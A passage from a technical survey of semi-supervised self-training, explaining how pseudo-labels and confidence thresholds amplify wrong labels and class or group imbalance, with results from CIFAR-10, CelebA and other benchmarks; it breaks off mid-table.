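Wrong labels can build up even when every class has the same number of examples. Arazo and colleagues showed this by training networks on CIFAR-10 with 500 or 4,000 labelled images. Their method used no confidence threshold and gave every unlabelled image a soft label, which the network updated after each epoch.

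They tested two additions to this naive method. One is mixup, an existing technique that trains on blends of two images and their labels:

$$x=\delta x_p+(1-\delta)x_q,\qquad y=\delta y_p+(1-\delta)y_q$$

Here $x_p$ and $x_q$ are two images, $y_p$ and $y_q$ are their labels, and $\delta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% dog picture and 30% wolf picture gets the label (0.7, 0.3). A network that gives this blend a 0.96 probability of "dog" incurs a higher loss than one that gives it 0.7. Mixup therefore reduces overconfidence, but it cannot correct a wrong pseudo-label.

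The other addition is a minimum number of true labels in each batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, a random batch contains only about one true label, so the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. Arazo and colleagues guaranteed at least 16 true labels per batch by showing the labelled images more often. The error rates on validation images were:

| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
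| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| With at least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Mixup accounts for most of the improvement with 4,000 labels, but with 500, neither addition is enough alone. A network trained on the 500 labels without pseudo-labels had a test error of 43.64%, so naive pseudo-labelling probably raised the error, though the training settings differed somewhat.

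They also measured the network's confidence in its wrong predictions. Under naive pseudo-labelling this confidence rose sharply during training, and mixup reduced it. The rise is more direct evidence of confirmation bias than the error rates, which could have other causes.

The experiment nearly isolates the effect of wrong labels from that of selection skew, because the classes are balanced and there is no selection. The loss also contains a balance term, which penalises the network if its average predictions depart from equal class shares, and a confidence term, which rewards confident predictions. When Arazo and colleagues raised the weight of the confidence term from 0.4 to 2, the error with 500 labels rose from 13.68% to 25.92%. When they also cut the weight of the balance term from 0.8 to 0.1, the error reached 83.96%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Even on balanced data,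 training a network to be confident in its own labels can fail if little keeps its predicted class shares close to the true ones. On imbalanced data, the balance term would pull the predictions towards the wrong shares.

Early pseudo-labelling mistakes affect final accuracy most. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) ran FlexMatch, a version of FixMatch with a separate threshold for each class, on artificial data in the shape of two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the model corrected few of its remaining errors. Wen and colleagues then supplied better pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering, for five epochs at different points in training. These improved final accuracy most when supplied at the start.

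Long training between rounds gives a model more time to fit its errors. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), models labelled the emotion in recordings and the words the speaker stressed. When each round lasted 50 epochs, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) in one test of stress labelling fell from about 0.45 to about 0.24. Rounds of 10 epochs gave the most reliable results, although rounds of 3 sometimes did better late in training.

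Language models can reinforce errors in the same way. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times, treats its most common answer as the pseudo-label and receives a reward for each answer that matches. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the most common answer is wrong, training rewards it and gives nothing to correct answers, so its lead over the other answers grows in the next round. The most common answer was wrong much more often on harder questions.

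### Repeated selection on real data

Shi, Li and Huang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds with Sparse and Imbalanced Annotations*, provide a comparison without a confidence filter, which we need to find out how much the filter adds to the drift. They used LabelMe, which contains photographs of streets, forests, coasts and other scenes in eight classes. Its 1,000 training images have an average of about 2.5 labels each, from 59 crowd workers. The model predicts the labels that each worker would have given to the images they didn't label. Each of 14 rounds adds 10,000 of these "pseudo-annotations" to the training data.

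Shi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- **Confidence-based selection** takes the predictions with the lowest entropy, whatever their class.
- **Random selection** ignores confidence and class.
- **Class-aware selection**, their own method, called Self-Crowd, takes the most confident predictions within each class and gives larger quotas to classes that the model predicts less often.

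They measured imbalance as the number of labels in the largest class minus the number in the smallest, divided by the total. It rose rapidly under confidence-based selection. Under random selection, the training data also became more imbalanced than the original annotations, but much less so. Test accuracy fell quickly in both cases but improved steadily under class-aware selection. The results are averages over 20 runs.

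The random control has no confidence filter that could favour the majority, so its drift must come from the predictions themselves, which already contain too many majority labels. The minority share also falls in the two-class example if the model keeps every pseudo-label and learns its next prior from them. It drops from 10% to 6.2%, 4.4% and 3.5% over three rounds, far more slowly than with the threshold. Removing the filter would therefore slow the drift but not stop it.

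The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The workers were right only 69% of the time on average, and the model learned to predict their mistakes as well, so wrong labels probably contributed to the decline under both methods. Fourteen rounds add up to 140,000 pseudo-annotations, but 59 workers and 1,000 images allow only 59,000 worker-image pairs. Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the later rounds are less informative than the early ones.

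In *TK-KNN*, Botzer, Vasquez and colleagues (2023) tested a fixed confidence threshold of 0.95 over 30 cycles of self-training. They trained a language model to classify short messages, such as questions to a bank, by what the user wants. When only 1% of the examples in CLINC150, a dataset with 151 classes, were labelled, accuracy rose for the first few cycles and then declined. They attribute the decline to a growing bias towards the easier classes.

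They did not report the class counts behind that curve, but another of their experiments supports the explanation. They compared taking the most confident predictions overall with taking the same total number in equal parts from each class:

| Dataset, 1% labelled | Most confident overall | Equal number per class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLINC150 | 38.4% | 51.4% |
| Banking77 | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| HWU64 | 54.9% | 54.1% |

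Balancing the selection improved accuracy considerably on two of the datasets and made no clear difference on the third. The amount of data was the same, so the gain must come from which examples the model added, though it could reflect more accurate labels as well as a better mix of classes. Botzer and colleagues did not test heavily imbalanced data, so this is evidence more about easy and hard classes than about common and rare ones.

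Accurate pseudo-labels do not guarantee a better model. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) used a confidence threshold of 0.95 to pseudo-label photographs of the sky. The accepted labels were much more reliable than the rejected predictions, but they over-represented clear skies and under-represented mixed clouds, whatever the number of labelled images. The model did not consistently outperform one that trained for longer on the labelled images alone.

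### A theory of repeated self-training

In *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, Takahashi (2022) calculates what happens over hundreds of rounds when the model relearns everything, including how to tell the classes apart. The data come from two normal distributions, as in the two-class example, but each point has very many features. The model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a bias term. It first trains on labelled data. In each later round, the previous model labels a fresh batch of unlabelled points, and a new model trains on those labels alone. Training penalises large weights but not a large bias term.

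When the two classes are equally common and there are many rounds, self-training performs almost as well as training on the same amount of data with true labels. It works best with soft labels and only a slight change to the model in each round, because the errors from individual batches then largely cancel while the useful information accumulates. A confidence threshold helps when there are few rounds but makes little difference when there are many.

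When one class is rarer, self-training still improves on the initial classifier but no longer matches training with true labels, even with the best choice of threshold and weight penalty. Takahashi traces the problem to the balance between the weights and the bias term. The error rate is

$$\rho\,H\!\left(\frac{m+B}{\sqrt{\Delta q}}\right)+(1-\rho)\,H\!\left(\frac{m-B}{\sqrt{\Delta q}}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the minority class's share of the data and $H(z)$ is the fraction of a standard normal distribution above $z$. $B$ is the bias term, with negative values favouring the majority. $m$ measures how well the weights line up with the direction that separates the classes, $q$ is the average squared weight, and $\Delta$ is the variance of each class.

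In each round the penalty shrinks the weights a little. Soft pseudo-labels do not restore them, because they only train the new model to match the old one. The bias term does not shrink in the same way, so it becomes large relative to the weights. As this ratio grows, the first $H$ approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so in the limit the model misclassifies every minority point and classifies every majority point correctly.

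In the two-class example, the log-odds are $2x + 2.20$, so the weight is 2, the bias term is 2.20 and the boundary between the labels lies at −1.10. If the weight shrinks to 1 while the bias term stays at 2.20, the evidence from $x$ counts half as much against the bias term. The boundary then moves to −2.20, and recall on the minority class falls from 46% to 12%.

The theory also predicts that, under certain assumptions, the direction of the weights keeps improving even when the classes are imbalanced. A model can therefore get better at ranking points by how likely they are to belong to the minority class while getting worse at placing the boundary.

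Takahashi proposes two repairs. The first keeps the bias term of the initial classifier, which learned from true labels. The second hardens the pseudo-labels by multiplying their log-odds by a factor that grows with each round. A factor of 3, for example, raises a target probability of 0.73 to 0.95. The new model must then produce larger scores than the old one, which counteracts the shrinking of the weights. With both repairs and no threshold, self-training nearly matched training with true labels even when the minority made up only 20% of the data. Without the repairs, a small gap remained even when the minority made up 49.5%.

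The derivation relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that mathematicians have not fully justified, so Takahashi presents the results as predictions, which agreed well with simulations. A more practical limitation is that the self-training procedure analysed drops the labelled data after the start and uses new unlabelled points in every round, whereas most real systems keep the labelled data and reuse the same unlabelled points. Keeping the initial bias term also works only if the labelled set is large enough to estimate that term well.

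### The same drift when the filter is correctness

Easy examples can crowd out hard ones even if the filter does not use confidence. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each model attempted 7,980 maths problems several times, and the researchers kept only the attempts that reached the known correct answer. They then trained the original model on those attempts and repeated the process for five rounds.

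This filter admits no wrong final answers, but it still favours problems the model already solves often. With eight attempts per problem, a problem the model always solves contributes eight training examples, one it solves once contributes one, and one it never solves contributes none. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the successful attempts and the hardest was almost absent.

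Over the rounds, problems that the model solved on every attempt took up a growing share of the training data, while the share of problems that it solved on one attempt in four shrank. Guo and colleagues call this growing imbalance the Matthew effect, a sociological term for advantages going to those who already have them. The written solutions to the hardest problems also became 56.5% shorter, and by the fifth round they were shorter than the solutions to easy ones. Some short solutions contained no reasoning at all. The training examples may therefore have become worse as well as less balanced, even though their answers were correct.

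Self-improvement with 16 attempts per problem still raised the average score of one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 31.2 to 41.4 points across three tests. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, after which the scores levelled off or fell. More attempts did not prevent this. A model with 16 attempts per problem was 3.9 points ahead of one with 4 after the first round, but 0.4 points behind after the fifth.

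Guo and colleagues also tried to rebalance the data. One method repeated the successful solutions to hard problems so that every solved problem appeared equally often. This cut the easiest level's share from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%, and the average score rose by 0.9 points. Another method restarted the model partway through successful solutions to obtain more solutions to hard problems. It changed the mix less but raised the score by 2.6 points. The results were less consistent for the other model, InternVL2.5-4B. With 16 attempts per problem, two of the four rebalancing methods raised its average score and two lowered it.

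## Which minority examples are lost, and whether the threshold is to blame

Self-training can lose a minority example in two ways. The classifier may give it the majority label, or it may give it the right label with too little confidence to pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers correctly labelled examples but also admits more mislabelled ones. In the two-class example, a threshold of 0.95 divides the 1,000 minority points as follows:

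| | Pass the threshold | Fail the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority label (right) | 58 | 403 |
| Majority label (wrong) | 85 | 454 |

The threshold rejects 403 points that the classifier labelled correctly. It also rejects 454 mislabelled points, many of them close to the centre of the minority class. Keeping these would have trained the next model to assign such points to the majority class.

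The minority share of labels fell from 10% to 6.2% without a threshold and to 0.9% with one. By this measure, the classifier accounts for 3.8 percentage points of the skew and the threshold for 5.3. The threshold's contribution is larger when measured by the ratio of majority to minority labels, which the classifier raises from 9 to 15 and the threshold from 15 to 112.

There is no single correct way to divide the blame between the threshold and the classifier, because the threshold disproportionately excludes minority examples only when the classifier already favours the majority. If we subtract the prior's contribution of 2.20 from the log-odds and keep the threshold at 0.95, minority labels make up 11.7% of the selection, slightly more than their true share.

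### High precision and low recall

*CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) measured FixMatch's precision and recall on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and labels for 10% of the training images. On a balanced test set, recall was 98.5% and 99.7% for the two largest classes and 8.4% for the smallest. Precision was 97.7% for the smallest class and 98.3% for the second smallest, but relatively low for the largest classes. The network rarely gave an image a minority label by mistake, but it mislabelled most minority images.

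In another experiment, they also measured recall on the unlabelled training images:

| Training images in class | Recall, test set | Recall, unlabelled images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| 2,997 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 1,796 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,077 | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| 645 | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| 387 | 47.6% | 49.7% |
| 232 | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| 139 | 59.0% | 65.6% |
| 83 | 8.9% | 14.9% |
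| 50 | 7.2% | 22.2% |

Recall does not fall steadily with class size. The class with 387 images has lower recall than the two classes below it, so some classes must be harder than others. The last two figures for unlabelled images are based on very few examples. The 22.2%, for instance, is 10 images out of 45.

The test figures describe the network's most likely label for every image, however low its confidence. They therefore don't show which pseudo-labels passed the threshold of 0.95. The two-class example gives a similar pattern with no threshold at all:

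| | Balanced test set, no threshold | Unlabelled pool, no threshold | Unlabelled pool, threshold 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority precision | 96% | 74% | 97% |
| Minority recall | 46% | 46% | 6% |
| Majority precision | 65% | 94% | 99% |
| Majority recall | 98% | 98% | 73% |

The prior makes the classifier less likely to assign minority labels, so it mislabels only a small share of majority points as minority. But majority points are nine times as common in the unlabelled pool, so only 74% of the minority labels are correct. The threshold raises this precision to 97% but discards most of the minority points that the classifier had labelled correctly.

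Precision may also be lower on the unlabelled images than on the test set, where Wei and colleagues measured it. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so a recall of 8.4% and a precision of 97.7% correspond to 84 correct labels and 2 wrong ones. The unlabelled set has only 45 images of this class and about 11,100 others. At the same error rates, the network would correctly label about four images of the class and wrongly assign two or three others to it, for a precision of about 60%. Two mistakes are too few for a reliable estimate, and a threshold would probably remove some of the errors. The precision of minority pseudo-labels is important for CReST because it adds them to the training set at a higher rate than majority ones.

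Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in other methods. With pseudo-labelling, mean teacher and MixMatch (a method that averages predictions over several altered copies of an image), large classes had high recall and low precision, and small classes had the reverse. Mean teacher and MixMatch have no confidence threshold, so the pattern can arise without one. In their study of CLIP, Wang and colleagues found that the classes with the most pseudo-labels had high recall but often lower precision.

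### Experiments that change the threshold

The most direct evidence against the threshold would be the fraction of each class that passes it and the labels of the rejected examples. *Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Adaptive Thresholding* (Guo and Li, 2022) argues that a fixed threshold discards too many correctly labelled minority examples. It shows that FixMatch has low recall on minority classes in a balanced test set, and that class-specific thresholds improve it. Test recall, however, does not measure how many correct labels the threshold rejected.

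Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *SeMi* that the hard examples below the threshold often come from small classes. They found that typically fewer than 80% of unlabelled images received a pseudo-label, but this figure covers all classes together, so it does not show how many images each class lost.

Yu, Li and Lee (2023), in *InPL*, tracked the precision and recall of the pseudo-labels themselves at thresholds of 0.95 and 0.6, again on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100. The lower threshold raised recall for the three smallest classes but substantially reduced precision over all classes. They also measured final accuracy at four thresholds, with one run each:

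| FixMatch's threshold | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |
| 0.80 | 74.1% |
| 0.70 | 71.5% |
| 0.60 | 73.6% |

The results show no clear trend, and the differences are hard to distinguish from chance. In a comparable experiment, accuracy at a threshold of 0.95 had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three runs. The results give no sign that lowering the threshold equally for all classes would solve the problem. This agrees with the two-class example, where minority labels are too rare even without a threshold.

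Yu and colleagues had more success when they replaced confidence with an energy score, which equals minus the logarithm of the sum of *e* raised to each raw score. Their method accepts a pseudo-label if its energy is below a cut-off. They reasoned that low energy means the image resembles the current training data. Raw scores of 4 and 1 give the same confidence (0.953) as scores of 10 and 7, but the energies are −4.05 and −10.05. The energy filter doubled the recall of pseudo-labels for the three smallest classes with little loss of precision. This change alone raised average accuracy from 73.0% to 76.1%. Changing the selection criterion can therefore help even when changing the confidence threshold does not.

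A confidence threshold can even help minority classes when training has balanced the classifier. *ABC* (2021) adds a second classifier to FixMatch and trains it on class-balanced samples. With an imbalance ratio of 100, removing the threshold from one of this classifier's losses reduced overall accuracy from 81.1% to 79.2% and minority-class accuracy from 72.0% to 67.8%.

### Correcting the threshold or the classifier

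Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment*, come closest to separating the two causes. They set aside some labelled images and used them to learn two corrections for FixMatch. One gives each class its own threshold, and the other adjusts the raw scores for each class before the network assigns pseudo-labels. They tested the corrections separately and together:

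| Correction | CIFAR-10, imbalance ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, imbalance ratio 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (FixMatch) | 67.8% | 56.5% |
| Thresholds only | 77.0% | 59.1% |
| Scores only | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Both | 77.7% | 59.4% |

On CIFAR-10, correcting the thresholds adds 9.2 points of accuracy and correcting the scores adds 8.9, but doing both adds only 9.9, so the two corrections mostly recover the same loss. We would expect this if a biased classifier and a fixed threshold together cause the loss, so we cannot assign each a separate share of it.

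The threshold seems to matter less when there are more labels. The experiment above used 500 labelled images in the largest CIFAR-10 class. With 1,500 in that class, FixMatch reached 77.5% accuracy, and two methods that vary the threshold by class reached 77.2% and 78.2%. ABC, which balances the classifier, reached 83.8%. Most of the remaining loss in this setting therefore came from the classifier.

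The classifier's bias also persists when the unlabelled data are not skewed the same way. *Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier* (2022) reversed the class sizes in the unlabelled data, so that the class with the fewest labelled images had the most unlabelled ones. FixMatch's pseudo-labels still had high recall on the classes with many labelled images and low recall on those with few.

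Suppose that, in the two-class example, 9,000 of the 10,000 unlabelled points belong to the class that is rare in the labelled data, and that the classifier and threshold stay the same. This class then receives only 26% of the selected labels, and about half of the selected labels for the other class are wrong. In the experiments by Li and colleagues with 500 labelled images in the largest class, FixMatch's accuracy was 73.0% with balanced unlabelled data, 67.8% when the unlabelled data had the same imbalance as the labelled data, and 62.5% when the imbalance was reversed.

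### Accuracy at higher imbalance ratios

Accuracy on a balanced test set falls as the imbalance ratio rises, but it also falls without self-training. Wei and colleagues compared a network trained only on labelled images with two semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10. The largest class had 1,500 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled images:

| Imbalance ratio | Labelled images only | MixMatch | FixMatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
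| 50 | 65.2% | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| 100 | 58.8% | 64.8% | 71.5% |
| 150 | 55.6% | 62.5% | 68.4% |

As the ratio rises from 50 to 150, accuracy falls by 9.6 points with labelled images only and by 10.8 points with FixMatch. FixMatch is still about 13 points more accurate at the highest ratio. Pseudo-labels and the threshold therefore cannot be the main cause of the decline.

Part of it comes from how researchers build these datasets. They keep the largest class the same size and shrink the others, so a higher imbalance ratio also means fewer images in total. A classifier that has correctly learned an imbalanced prior also does badly on a balanced test set. In the two-class example, the Bayes-optimal classifier would score 72% on such a set, while one with an equal prior would score 84%.

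Imbalance lowers FixMatch's accuracy more when labels are scarce. With labels for 10% of the images, its accuracy was 80.1% at an imbalance ratio of 50, 67.3% at 100 and 59.7% at 200. At a ratio of 200, the smallest class has 25 training images, of which two or three have labels.

The decline is largest in the small classes. Yu and colleagues report FixMatch's overall accuracy and its accuracy on minority classes, with labels for 20% of the images in each class:

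| Imbalance ratio | All classes | Minority classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 72.3% | 53.8% |
| 150 | 68.5% | 45.8% |
| 200 | 66.3% | 42.4% |

Minority accuracy fell by 11.4 points and overall accuracy by 6.0. If the minority classes are the five smallest of the ten, they account for nearly all of the overall decline.

### Datasets with natural imbalance

Most of this evidence comes from datasets that researchers made imbalanced by deleting images. ImageNet127 is instead imbalanced because it merges the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 127 broader ones of unequal size. The largest, "mammal", has 277,601 training images, and the smallest, "butterfly", has 969, an imbalance ratio of 286.

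With labels for 10% of these images, Wei and colleagues obtained an average recall of 46.0% from the labelled images alone and 65.8% from FixMatch. A network trained with all the labels reached 75.8%. FixMatch therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap, despite its fixed threshold and a much higher imbalance ratio than in most CIFAR-10 experiments. The smallest class still had about 97 labelled images, compared with 5 in the CIFAR-10 experiment where recall fell to 8.4%. The number of labelled examples in a class may matter as much as its share of the data. These averages could still hide poor recall in some small classes.

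Semi-Aves, a collection of bird photographs, has 200 species with between 15 and 53 labelled training images each, an imbalance ratio of only about 3.5. Li and colleagues obtained 59.9% accuracy with FixMatch and 60.6% after correcting both the thresholds and the scores. When they added unlabelled photographs of 800 other species, FixMatch's accuracy fell to 52.6%, and the corrections raised it to 56.4%. With this mild imbalance, the added species reduced accuracy far more than the fixed threshold did.

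### When imbalanced unlabelled data help

Yang and Xu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*, argue that unlabelled data help minority classes even if the unlabelled data are imbalanced too. They trained a classifier on imbalanced labelled images, used it to label five times as many unlabelled ones, and trained a final model on both. They did this once rather than over many rounds, and the procedure they describe has no confidence threshold. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With an imbalance ratio of 100 in the labelled data, the test errors were:

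| Unlabelled data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.64% | 19.98% |
| Balanced | 17.48% | 13.02% |
| Imbalance ratio 50 | 18.42% | 13.73% |
| Imbalance ratio 100 | 18.74% | 14.65% |
| Imbalance ratio 200 | 20.06% | 15.04% |

Even unlabelled data twice as imbalanced as the labelled data reduced the error by a quarter to a third. In a similar test with an imbalance ratio of 50, the smallest classes improved the most and the largest hardly changed.

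These results are compatible with FixMatch's poor recall on minority classes, because Yang and Xu compare self-training with training without unlabelled data. Self-training can do better than that and still recognise far fewer minority examples than majority ones. The benefit may also be limited to the first round. When Wei and colleagues repeatedly added all of FixMatch's pseudo-labels to the labelled set and retrained, accuracy did not improve over successive rounds.

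Yang and Xu support their argument with a theorem about two normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and equal variance. The best boundary between two equally common classes is the midpoint of the means. To estimate it, they average the points with each pseudo-label separately and take the midpoint of the two averages. With more unlabelled data, this estimate approaches

$$\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}+\Delta\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}$$

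where $\Delta$ is the precision of the first class's pseudo-labels minus the precision of the second's. An imbalance in the unlabelled data makes the estimate less certain, because one of the averages then rests on few points, but more data compensate for this. More data do not remove the error from unequal precision.

In the two-class example without a threshold, precision is 94% for majority labels and 74% for minority labels, so $\Delta$ is 0.20. With means of +1 and −1, the formula gives a boundary of 0.20, much closer to the ideal of 0 for classes of equal size than the original classifier's boundary of −1.10.

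The theorem makes two assumptions that favour self-training. First, the estimate gives both classes equal weight however many labels each receives, whereas a network trained in the ordinary way also learns how common each label is. Second, correctly labelled points are assumed to be typical of their class. A confidence threshold violates this second assumption in the two-class example, because the correctly labelled minority points that pass it lie far from the centre of their class.

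The experiments also had favourable conditions. The smallest CIFAR-10 class had 50 labelled images, ten times as many as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The unlabelled images came from a much larger collection in which most images belong to none of the ten classes. Yang and Xu selected them by training a separate classifier and ranking images by its confidence in each class, so the unlabelled set consisted of images that a classifier could already recognise easily.

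As Yang and Xu mixed more irrelevant images into the unlabelled data, self-training helped less and eventually did harm. At an imbalance ratio of 50, at least 60% of the unlabelled images had to be relevant for self-training to help. At exactly 60%, it helped only if the relevant images were no more imbalanced than the labelled data. They warn that medical diagnosis may meet neither condition, because patients with a rare disease remain scarce even in a large collection of unlabelled records, and many of the other records involve different diseases or symptoms.

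## Groups that are not classes: spurious attributes and demographic groups

A class can be common and accurately labelled overall while one part of it is rare and often mislabelled. A standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond. Most of the blond people are women, so a network can improve its guesses by recognising gender. Researchers call this a spurious correlation because the attribute (gender) predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine it.

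The label and the attribute together define four groups. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, give these counts for two-thirds of CelebA's training images:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not blond | 47,750 | 44,617 |
| Blond | 15,240 | 906 |

The imbalance ratio is only 5.7 between the two classes but 53 between the largest and smallest groups. Balancing the classes would still leave blond men underrepresented, because they are 5.6% of the blond images and so would make up about 3% of a selection that was half blond and half not.

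A network can exceed a fixed threshold of 0.95 on a man's photograph by recognising only his gender. Only 2% of the men are blond, so a calibrated network that recognised gender but ignored hair would give every man a 0.98 probability of "not blond" and every woman 0.76. Correcting for the class prior would reduce the men's probability only to 0.90, because blond hair is much rarer among men than in the whole dataset.

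Researchers measure the damage by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies worst. With ordinary training, a network averages 95.6% accuracy on CelebA but reaches only 47.2% on its worst group, usually blond men. The average hardly reflects this failure because blond men are less than 1% of the data.

### How a confidence threshold affects the worst group

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured how selective classification affects each group. In selective classification, a model answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance so that a doctor can decide. The researchers trained networks on five fully labelled datasets and varied the threshold on test data.

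Their analysis uses the margin, which combines confidence and correctness in one number. For two classes, they define confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted label, so a probability of 0.95 becomes 1.47. The margin equals this confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ therefore keeps right predictions with margins of at least $\tau$ and wrong ones with margins of at most $-\tau$. If $F(\tau)$ is the fraction of a group with a margin below $\tau$, the accuracy on the examples that pass is

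$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

Their main theorem covers symmetric margin distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that each equal step left from the mean cuts off at least as large a fraction of the remaining tail as the step before. Normal distributions have this property. For a group with such a distribution, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the model is right at least half the time without a threshold. If the model is right less than half the time, raising the threshold never improves accuracy and usually lowers it. Most of the distribution then lies below zero, so confident correct predictions run out faster than confident mistakes.

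The two-class example meets these conditions. The margins of the minority points follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.10, just on the wrong side of zero. Accuracy on the points that pass is:

| Threshold | All points | Minority points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.0% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 98.7% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 99.6% | 37% |

Jones and colleagues found the same pattern on CelebA. Average accuracy rose with the threshold, while accuracy on the worst group fell. Within that group, the network was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

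The worst groups in the other datasets did somewhat better. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of the examples raised worst-group accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group improved more, from 77% to 95%. Results were mixed on Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds), CivilComments (online comments that may be toxic) and CheXpert-device (chest X-rays).

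The X-ray task is to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on tubes and other devices. Patients with fluid but no device are the smallest group (5,467 of 112,100 training images), and their condition may still be undiagnosed. Jones and colleagues strengthened the correlation by choosing training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them.

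They also compared each model with a "group-agnostic reference", an imaginary filter that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but chooses them without regard to group. In the two-class example at a threshold of 0.95, this filter would give the minority class an accuracy of 83%, twice the actual 41%. The real thresholds did worse than this reference on the worst group in all five datasets.

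Pseudo-labelling with a threshold uses the same filter, so the accuracy of a group's accepted predictions is also the accuracy of its pseudo-labels. If a network like the one trained on CelebA labelled new photographs, most of the blond men whose predictions passed the threshold would enter the training set as "not blond". A higher threshold would make their labels less accurate, contrary to the usual argument that strict thresholds give cleaner labels. The experiments don't show how much harm those labels would do in the next round of training, because Jones and colleagues never retrained a model on its own predictions.

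*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the harm from abstention to uncertainty that is concentrated in under-represented groups. In self-training, a confidence threshold would exclude these uncertain examples. Many of the errors on blond men in CelebA are also confident, so they would pass the threshold. Measuring both how many of a group's examples pass and how many of those are wrong is therefore useful, as *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) does for vision-language models on Waterbirds and another image collection.

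Jones and colleagues largely solved the problem by changing how they trained the network. They used Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\text{average loss on group } g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. With these networks, a stricter threshold improved worst-group accuracy at a rate close to that of the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. However, group DRO requires a group label for every training image, and few datasets include these labels.

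### Pseudo-labels for the missing attribute

Nam and colleagues use pseudo-labels to supply this information. In their method, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), the hair colour of every training image is known and the gender is missing from nearly all of them. The model therefore pseudo-labels the attribute, not the class. The method works as follows:

1. Take a small set of images with both hair colour and gender labels. Use half to train a gender predictor and half to tune it.
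2. Divide the images without gender labels into three parts. Train a predictor with two parts and use it to label the third, then repeat until every part has labels.
3. During training, combine each image's predicted gender with its known hair colour to assign it to a group.
4. Set a threshold of 0.95 for the group with the fewest labelled images, here blond men, and count the images that pass.
5. Give every other group the lowest threshold at which it contributes no more images than blond men do.
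6. When training ends, predict the gender of every image with no threshold, and train the hair-colour classifier on these groups with Group DRO.

Step 5 chooses the smallest threshold $\tau_g$ for group $g$ that satisfies

$$|L_g|+|U_g(\tau_g)|\;\le\;|L_{\min}|+|U_{\min}(0.95)|$$

where $L_g$ is the set of labelled images in the group, $U_g(\tau_g)$ is the set of images that the predictor assigns to the group with confidence of at least $\tau_g$, and "min" marks the smallest group.

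The hardest test used 5% of CelebA's validation set, or 993 images. The half for training the predictor contained only four blond men. Nam and colleagues counted the images in use at the point where the predictor was most accurate on its worst group:

| | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Blond men's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlabelled data, true groups | 47,750 | 44,617 | 15,240 | 906 | 0.83% |
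| Used with a fixed threshold | 45,897 | 43,201 | 15,344 | 712 | 0.68% |
| Used with group thresholds | 501 | 528 | 681 | 716 | 29.5% |

The fixed threshold reduced blond men's share by about a fifth. This skew is small compared with the two-class example because 97% of the images passed. Group thresholds nearly equalised the groups by discarding almost all the images, leaving only 2,426 in use.

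The last two rows count images by predicted group, so we cannot tell from them how many images of real blond men the predictor used. We can infer some errors because the hair colours are known. In total, 15,344 images passed the fixed threshold as predicted blond women, but the data contain only 15,240 images of blond women, so at least 104 of those that passed must show men.

Nam and colleagues also measured how often the predictor recognised the right gender in each group:

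| Training of the gender predictor | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
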